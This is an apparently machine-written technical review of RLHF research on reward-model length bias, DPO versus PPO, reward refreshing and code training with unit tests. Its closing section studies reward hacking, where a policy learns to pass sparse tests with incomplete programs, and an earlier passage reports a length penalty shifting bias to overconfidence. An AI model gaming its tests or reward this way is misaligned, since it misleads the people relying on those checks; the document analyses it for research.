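For each pair, the gradient of the loss with respect to the main expert's gap has magnitude $\sigma(-\Delta_{\text{main}}-\Delta_{\text{bias}})$. If the main expert scores both answers equally, its gap is 0, and without the bias expert the magnitude would be 0.5. When the chosen answer is longer and the bias expert's gap is 2, the magnitude drops to 0.12. When the chosen answer is shorter and the bias expert's gap is $-2$, it rises to 0.88. The main expert therefore learns most from pairs where length doesn't predict which answer was chosen.

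The new method had its largest effect on a policy that started from Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model. On HH-RLHF prompts, its answers averaged 513 in length (apparently in characters) before PPO, 689 after plain PPO and 586 after PPO with the new method. The ordinary reward model gave the two PPO policies almost equal scores, 2.05 and 2.04. In human evaluation, with ties counted as half a win, the new policy scored 57.5% against plain PPO and 54.2% against the SFT model. Plain PPO may therefore have made the answers slightly worse, though the human evaluation was small. For the other two starting models, the method shortened answers by less than 4%.

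The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for the reward model built on BLOOMZ, from 0.26 to 0.24 for LLaMA and from 0.18 to 0.14 for Alpaca. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not remove length bias completely.

It is also unclear what the bias-only expert learned. In a test of different model sizes, it predicted 66.7% of human choices at 7.1 billion parameters, compared with 67.5% for the main expert. At 560 million, the figures were 56.4% and 57.1%. Length alone can hardly explain 66.7%, because the chosen answers in HH-RLHF are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. When the group trained a policy on the bias-only expert alone, the answers had an average length of 684, about the same as under plain PPO. A reward for length alone should have pushed them towards the maximum. The bias-only expert probably learned much of what an ordinary reward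 model learns. If so, the method also steered the main expert away from some real signs of quality.

### Length under DPO

DPO lengthens answers too. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, used it to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, where chosen answers average 79.6 tokens, about 5% more than the 75.7 for rejected ones. The DPO model's answers were about twice as long on average.

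Their fix subtracts $\alpha$ times the answer's length from the reward. Working through the DPO derivation again gives

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\Delta_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha|y_c| - \alpha|y_r|\big)\big],
$$

where $\Delta_{\text{DPO}}$ is the usual difference in implicit rewards and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. This has the same structure as the Fudan product of experts, but a hand-written length term takes the place of the bias-only expert. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer starts with a lead of 1, so it teaches the policy less. The hand-written term cannot absorb anything except length, which avoids the doubt about what the small model had learned. At similar answer lengths, the corrected models' win rates were up to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge.

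The data may not be the only cause. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length, and reports that correcting for this made answers 10–40% shorter and improved performance. Length is harder to control over repeated rounds of DPO. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), both a simple length penalty and Park and colleagues' method reduced length only to a limited extent.

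### Does removing one bias create another?

Length bias is still a problem in recent reinforcement learning. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled the average answer length of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescales rewards within each group of answers kept the average at 1,178 while raising the ArenaHard score from 77.2 to 92.8.

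Other work corrects the reward model itself. The method in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) had the lowest correlation between reward and length of those compared, but it was still 0.468. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) reports correlations near zero for length, tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Its method is also called PRISM but is unrelated to the PRISM Dou co-wrote.

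A low correlation between reward and length on a fixed set of answers may be a poor guide to what happens when a policy optimises the reward. Of the three reward models in the Fudan results, Alpaca's had the weakest correlation with length, yet plain PPO lengthened the Alpaca policy's answers the most.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* how a length penalty can backfire. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and deducted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The model's answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its multiple-choice accuracy held steady. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Once longer answers no longer earned a higher reward, training reinforced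 expressions of confidence, which the reward model also overrated.

They also prove that an evaluator cannot tell whether a bias has gone or has only moved from any score computed on a fixed set of answers, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. To tell, the evaluator has to train or select policies with the corrected reward and measure several features of their answers. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reports enough evidence to show that a bias went away. Shen and colleagues did train policies and have people judge them, which is better than a correlation alone, but they did not check for features such as overconfidence or flattery.

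### Keeping up with a changing policy

Even a reward model with clean labels and no length bias would have to score answers unlike those in its training data, because PPO keeps changing the policy. Wang and colleagues found that the scores of different answers to the same prompt then become more similar, so they give less guidance on which answer is better.

They first tried contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar internal representations to two slightly altered copies of one input and different representations to different inputs. This made the reward steadier during PPO and the final answers slightly better.

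MetaRM, their more ambitious method, refreshes the reward model without new human labels. It samples $k$ answers $s_1,\dots,s_k$ to a prompt from the current policy and measures how far apart their scores are:

$$
\mathcal{J}_\theta = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(|r_\theta(x,s_i) - r_\theta(x,s_j)|\big).
$$

Each update to the reward model's parameters, $\theta$, has two steps. The ascent step temporarily moves the parameters to $\theta' = \theta + \eta\nabla\mathcal{J}_\theta$, which spreads the scores of the new answers further apart. The descent step computes the ordinary preference loss on old labelled pairs at $\theta'$ and applies its gradient to the original parameters, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\theta'}$. This is meant to make the model learn more from the old comparisons that also help separate the new answers. After retraining the reward model, the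 group runs PPO again and repeats the cycle.

Human judges compared the policy from each round with the SFT model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the policy won.

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 44 | 54 |
| 2 | 63 | 65 | 57 |
| 3 | 72 | 69 | 63 |
| 4 | 68 | 65 | 77 |
| 5 | not reported | not reported | 69 |

The best rounds also beat ordinary PPO, by 58% to 18% on harmlessness, 67% to 5% on helpfulness and 54% to 27% on summaries. But in round four of the dialogue task, the reward kept rising while the win rate fell. The researchers conclude that the reward may no longer be reliable in later rounds.

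One possible reason is that the formula for $\mathcal{J}$ uses the absolute difference between scores, so it increases whether the better or the worse answer moves ahead. Only the old labels show which answer is better, and they cover answers from an earlier policy. A reward model that overrates length could widen the gaps by favouring long answers even more. Wang and colleagues show that MetaRM's score gaps are larger, but not that the new model ranks the policy's latest answers more accurately. The win rates are better evidence, but they support only a few rounds of refreshing.

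### Scoring against a reference answer

Dou's later work includes POLAR, a reward model that scores an answer by comparing it with a reference answer to the same prompt instead of judging it in isolation. Dou co-led POLAR in July 2025, during an internship at Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its two stages of training.

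Pre-training needs no human labels. The reward model is given three answers to one prompt, two from the same language model and one from a different one, and learns to score the matching pair higher than a mismatched one. In the second stage, annotators rank three answers. The best becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. During PPO, the policy earns more reward the closer its answer is to the reference.

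With the 7-billion-parameter POLAR as its reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 improved from 47.4 to 56.3 on average across 20 benchmarks. A conventional reward model ten times the size of POLAR brought it only to 49.6. That comparison favours POLAR, which had reference answers to work from during PPO while the conventional model did not. The ablations, on a different policy model, are more informative:

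| Reward model (7 billion parameters) | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 56.5 |
| Conventional, no reference answer | 59.7 |
| Reference answer, no pre-training | 60.8 |
| Full POLAR | 63.2 |

Pre-training accounts for about 2.4 points and the reference answer for about 1. Supervised fine-tuning on the references left the score at 56.4, so the gain did not come from the extra data alone.

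Dou and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy on human preferences was a poor predictor of its usefulness in training. The versions of POLAR with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters predicted preferences about equally well, but the larger one produced a much better Llama policy, which scored 56.3 against 52.7. Zheng and colleagues had similarly found in 2023 that equally accurate reward models gave different PPO results. POLAR's main practical drawback is that every training prompt needs a good reference answer.

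Two other 2026 papers that Dou co-wrote address narrower faults, according to their abstracts. DARM addresses reward models that judge an answer while largely ignoring the prompt, and adds a term to the loss that keeps the score sensitive to the prompt. VRPO is designed for noisy rewards, and strengthens the critic so that it can filter out some of the noise before it reaches the policy. VRPO outperformed both PPO and GRPO on dialogue, mathematics and science questions, which is an argument for keeping the critic that GRPO removes.

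## Hard and unfamiliar inputs, and the comparison with DPO

A policy can neglect part of its task even when the reward is accurate, because PPO maximises average reward. If half the prompts are easy and half are hard, gaining 2 points on each easy prompt raises the average as much as gaining 1 point on every prompt, and the easy points usually come sooner. The training curves in Zheng and colleagues' October 2023 paper on group-invariant learning show this, with reward rising quickly but unsteadily in one group of outputs and slowly in the other.

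### Penalising the gap between easy and hard

Robust training methods often need people to sort the data into groups beforehand. That is expensive, and in reinforcement learning the groups would soon be out of date because the policy's answers keep changing. Zheng and colleagues use the critic to sort the data instead. They add a classifier to its final layer to estimate the probability that a prompt and its answer belong to each of two groups. Training then alternates between two steps.

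In one step, the classifier learns to sort outputs so that the groups' average returns, $R_1$ and $R_2$, differ as much as possible. The measure is the variance of the group returns, which for two groups is

$$
\mathcal{R}_{\text{var}} = \frac{(R_1-R_2)^2}{4}.
$$

In the other step, the policy learns to maximise its average return minus $\beta_{\text{policy}}\mathcal{R}_{\text{var}}$. If the easy group averages 4 and the hard group 2, the variance is 1. Raising the easy group to 6 lifts the overall average from 3 to 4, but also raises the variance to 4. Raising both groups by 1 gives the same average and leaves the variance at 1, so it scores higher on this objective, though by only 0.03 with the paper's weight of 0.01.

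A heavier weight is risky because the policy can also close the gap by doing worse on the easy group. That may be why the policy trained with a weight of 1 lost to PPO with an ordinary KL penalty. It won 27.4% of comparisons and lost 36.9% on harmful prompts, and won 23.7% and lost 33.3% on summaries.

The method also adapts the KL penalty by multiplying its usual weight, 0.05, by the probability that an output belongs to the high-return group. A 90% probability gives a weight of 0.045, and a 10% probability gives 0.005. Zheng and colleagues want to restrain the policy where high rewards come easily and let it explore where they don't. But a low return doesn't always mean a hard prompt. The answer may be poor, or the reward model may underrate it. If the reward model underrates it, the looser penalty gives the policy more freedom where the reward is wrong.

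### How the method did against PPO and DPO

The experiments used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on HH-RLHF dialogues and summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the new method won and lost, as judged by GPT-4. The rest were ties.

| Opponent | Harmful prompts | Helpful prompts | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 58.9 / 19.8 | 39.6 / 7.7 | 77.8 / 9.8 |
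| PPO, no KL penalty | 58.2 / 16.5 | 40.1 / 4.8 | 46.3 / 32.2 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 40.4 / 25.9 | 29.5 / 6.7 | 34.1 / 17.7 |
| DPO | 29.6 / 29.5 | 33.2 / 13.9 | 30.4 / 21.5 |

Human judges produced similar figures against DPO: 30.5 to 26.5, 30.3 to 13.2 and 32.1 to 22.3.

DPO came closest to the new method in all three columns. It tied on harmful prompts, where PPO with a KL penalty lost by 14.5 points. The group doesn't report a direct comparison of DPO and ordinary PPO, but these results suggest that DPO would have won, at least on harmful prompts.

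The evaluation has two problems. First, GPT-4 was told to "assess the potential harm" of the answers, even for summaries and ordinary questions, which may explain some of the many ties. The human judges also considered usefulness and quality, so their agreement with GPT-4 is reassuring. Second, the significance test compares the results with an equal three-way split between wins, ties and losses, so a method with 20% wins, 60% ties and 20% losses could pass without being any better than its opponent.

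Most of the improvement came from the penalty on the gap. The next table shows each version's lead over PPO with a KL penalty, measured as wins minus losses in percentage points.

| Version | Harmful prompts | Helpful prompts | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 14.5 | 22.8 | 16.4 |
| Gap penalty only | 6.7 | 15.4 | 8.4 |
| Adaptive KL penalty only | 1.0 | 3.9 | 4.9 |

The researchers also tried an older method, Group DRO, which trains for the worst-performing group instead of penalising the gap. With the same automatic sorting, Group DRO beat PPO by 9.3, 7.3 and 3.1 points.

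To test unfamiliar inputs, Zheng and colleagues took harmful prompts from another dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and replaced the Reddit posts with news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. In most comparisons, the new method won more often on these inputs than on familiar ones. On summaries, its losses to PPO without a KL penalty fell from 32.2% to 12.8%, but its win rate against DPO and the SFT model dropped slightly. The method seems to generalise better than PPO without a KL penalty, but the evidence that it generalises better than DPO is weaker.

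### StepCoder: when success is rare

With code, a computer can check the answer. StepCoder runs each program against unit tests, which compare its output with the expected output for given inputs. The reward is $+1$ if the program passes every test, $-0.3$ if it fails any test, $-0.6$ if it crashes and $-1$ if it doesn't compile. This avoids a learned reward model and its biases, but a hard problem may yield almost no successes to learn from.

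Dou and colleagues trace the difficulty to conditional statements, the points where a program branches. Suppose a solution needs three branches and the policy writes each one correctly with probability 0.3. If the branches are independent and the rest of the code is right, the whole program succeeds with probability $0.3^3$, or 2.7%. StepCoder samples 16 programs per problem, so at least one would succeed only about 35% of the time. If the first two branches are already in place, each program succeeds 30% of the time, and at least one of the 16 succeeds 99.7% of the time.

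The curriculum uses this fact by first giving the policy the problem and most of a known solution, so that it has to write only the end. Each time its success rate passes a threshold, the starting point moves back to an earlier conditional statement, until the policy writes the whole program from the description alone. To save time, the starting point can skip several conditional statements at once, so a solution with nine takes three stages. The supplied code doesn't count towards the policy's update, since the policy didn't write it.

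StepCoder's other part deals with misplaced credit. In one example, a test input ran only 75% of the code. If the program passed, ordinary PPO would still reinforce the other 25%, although those lines had no effect on the result. StepCoder masks the tokens that never ran, leaving them out of the loss.

For training and testing, the group cleaned up APPS, an existing collection of programming problems. It removed or corrected problems with missing outputs, broken solutions and similar faults, and kept 7,456 problems as APPS+. All the versions below start from the same 6.7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct. The figures are the percentage of problems each version solved on the first attempt.

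| Method | All APPS+ problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.2 | 3.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.8 | 6.4 |
| PPO | 31.7 | 5.0 |
| StepCoder, masking only | 34.6 | 7.1 |
| StepCoder, curriculum only | 35.5 | 8.6 |
| StepCoder | 36.1 | 8.6 |

The overall gain over PPO is 4.4 points, or about 80 of the 1,840 test problems. The curriculum or masking alone gives most of that gain, so their benefits overlap. On the 140 competition problems, the rise from 5.0% to 8.6% means solving 12 instead of 7, so the large relative gain comes from only five problems. Adding masking to the curriculum did not improve the competition result.

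The gains were smaller on other benchmarks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, StepCoder scored 78.7% and both the starting model and PPO scored 78.0%, a difference of one problem. On MBPP, another set of simple Python tasks, StepCoder reached 67.0%, compared with 65.0% for PPO and 64.2% for the starting model.

Supervised fine-tuning on APPS+ did far worse, cutting the HumanEval score from 78.0% to 55.5% and the MBPP score from 64.2% to 54.8% while adding only 0.6 points on APPS+ itself. Dou and colleagues found that most of the new errors were incorrect programs, and a minority were due to wrong function names. Reinforcement learning on the same problems did little or no damage, which may be a better argument for it than the one extra HumanEval problem it solved.

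StepCoder needs a correct solution to every training problem, because its curriculum has to start near the end of one. The group also didn't compare StepCoder with DPO.

### PPO against DPO on preferences and code

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), most of them at Tsinghua University, made that comparison two months later in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, which tested both methods on dialogue and code. On HH-RLHF, again with Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer in 42% of comparisons and the DPO model's in 30%. On SafeRLHF, which has separate labels for safety and helpfulness, the PPO model's answers were safe 99.5% of the time and the DPO model's 95.8%, and the PPO model's answers were also more helpful.

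Xu and colleagues use three possible answers, A, B and C, to illustrate how DPO can favour answers outside its preference data. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never produces C. The data contain a single comparison, in which A beats B. DPO can reach its lowest loss by giving B zero probability, even if C then gets 90% of the probability. PPO's KL penalty rules out giving C any probability, because the reference model gives it none.

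Real models behaved similarly. When the SFT model had been trained on unrelated data, DPO produced safe answers only 55.4% of the time on SafeRLHF. Fine-tuning the SFT model on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised this to 71.8%. The researchers then had that model write new answers, labelled them with a reward model and repeated DPO over several rounds. The safety rate rose to 99.9%, about the same as with PPO, though the answers were still less helpful than PPO's.

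PPO beat DPO only after careful tuning. With a batch of 64 examples, PPO cut the share of introductory APPS problems that a 34-billion-parameter model could solve in five attempts from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages brought the figure back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and a reference model that slowly follows the policy raised it to 44.4%. The last change departs from the Fudan recipe, where the reference model stays fixed. Zheng and colleagues had also used a batch of 64 in the group-invariant experiments, where their PPO baseline did poorly against DPO. The small batch is probably not the main reason, because batch size made almost no difference in Xu and colleagues' dialogue tests.

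The widest gap was on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The SFT model solved 15.2% of them, PPO 22.4% and DPO none. The zero suggests that the DPO run broke down, and the researchers found that it was producing meaningless code. PPO also learned by testing programs that the policy had just written, while DPO learned by comparing correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset. Repeated DPO on the model's own programs solved 3.2%, still far less than the SFT model solved without further training.

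Other work from 2024 found a smaller difference. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), Ivison and colleagues measured a 2.5% improvement from using PPO instead of DPO, and an 8% improvement from better preference data. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) reports that DPO has matched or beaten PPO at controlling sentiment and at summarisation.

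### Fresh answers matter more than the loss

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated the effect of the loss function from the effect of learning from fresh answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with offline DPO, whose answers all come from the starting model, with online DPO, which generates new answers at every step, and with semi-online versions that update the generating model every 5, 10 or 100 steps. They used GRPO, which omits PPO's critic, to represent conventional reinforcement learning.

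On Math500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the starting model scored 47.4% and offline DPO 53.7%. Online DPO and GRPO both scored between 58% and 59%, and so did DPO with a refresh every 100 steps. For open-ended requests, a reward model ranked the answers during training and GPT-4 judged the results:

| Method | AlpacaEval win rate | ArenaHard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 |
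| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 |

The AlpacaEval figures include a correction for answer length. Nearly all of DPO's disadvantage disappeared once it learned from fresh answers, which suggests that stale data had caused most of it, but the experiment didn't include PPO. *Humanline* (2025) reports two findings from earlier studies that are consistent with this explanation: online DPO closes much of the gap with PPO but not all of it, and PPO trained offline on fixed data performs about as well as offline DPO.

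Online DPO needs a way to judge the fresh answers, and for open-ended requests Lanchantin and colleagues used a reward model. The method therefore loses much of the simplicity that made DPO attractive and takes on the reward model's errors.

The ranking also depends on model size and the task. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 58.0% after training with a variant of GRPO, 54.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 49.1% after DPO. On the harder MATH benchmark, the five methods scored within 0.54 points of one another, and the GRPO variant came fourth.

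Li compared 20 versions of DPO's loss at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs each, and none was significantly better than the original. SimPO, which drops the reference model and divides an answer's log-probability by its length, was 11.5 points worse. At 7 billion parameters, however, SimPO came first, with 85.8% to DPO's 83.9%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends SimPO as the default for most practitioners, which looks like poor advice for small models.

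Li's study does not settle whether PPO or DPO works better, because it has no PPO runs and no online reinforcement learning on models above 1.5 billion parameters. Some of its scores also depend on formatting as much as on mathematical ability. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under strict marking and 62.9% when the marking program accepted answers in other formats.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* suggests choosing DPO when the preference data are good and varied, and PPO when they are sparse or the policy has to discover answers that the data don't contain. It estimates that PPO takes four to eight times as much training as DPO. The advice fits most of these results. PPO's advantage was moderate on HH-RLHF, where preference data are plentiful, and largest on competitive programming, where good answers are rare.

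### Programs that pass weak tests

Xu and colleagues call feedback from test cases "nearly perfect", but its accuracy depends on the tests, and APPS+ has an average of only three per problem. If test inputs are chosen at random, a program that gives the wrong output for one input in five passes three tests with probability $0.8^3$, or 51%, and twenty tests with probability 1.2%. When a faulty program passes every test, it earns the full reward, and PPO then makes similar programs more likely. Carefully chosen tests catch more faults than random ones, but three can't cover many branches.

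This is reward hacking without a learned reward model. Srivastava and Aggarwal list exploiting loopholes in reward functions as one of the field's persistent problems, and a missing test is such a loophole. A policy can benefit from a missing test even without access to the tests. If its programs tend to skip unusual cases, such as an empty list, and the tests rarely include them, the shorter program usually gets the same reward as the complete one.

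StepCoder's masking stops PPO from reinforcing a faulty branch that no test has run, but it also gives the policy no signal to correct that branch. A program that leaves the branch out can still earn a reward of $+1$ if all of its remaining code runs and passes the tests.

The APPS+ scores can't show how often this happens, because they are also based on passing a few tests per program. MBPP has few tests too, with three per problem. To find out, an evaluator would have to run programs from both the trained model and the starting model against a much larger set of tests and compare how much each model's pass rate drops.
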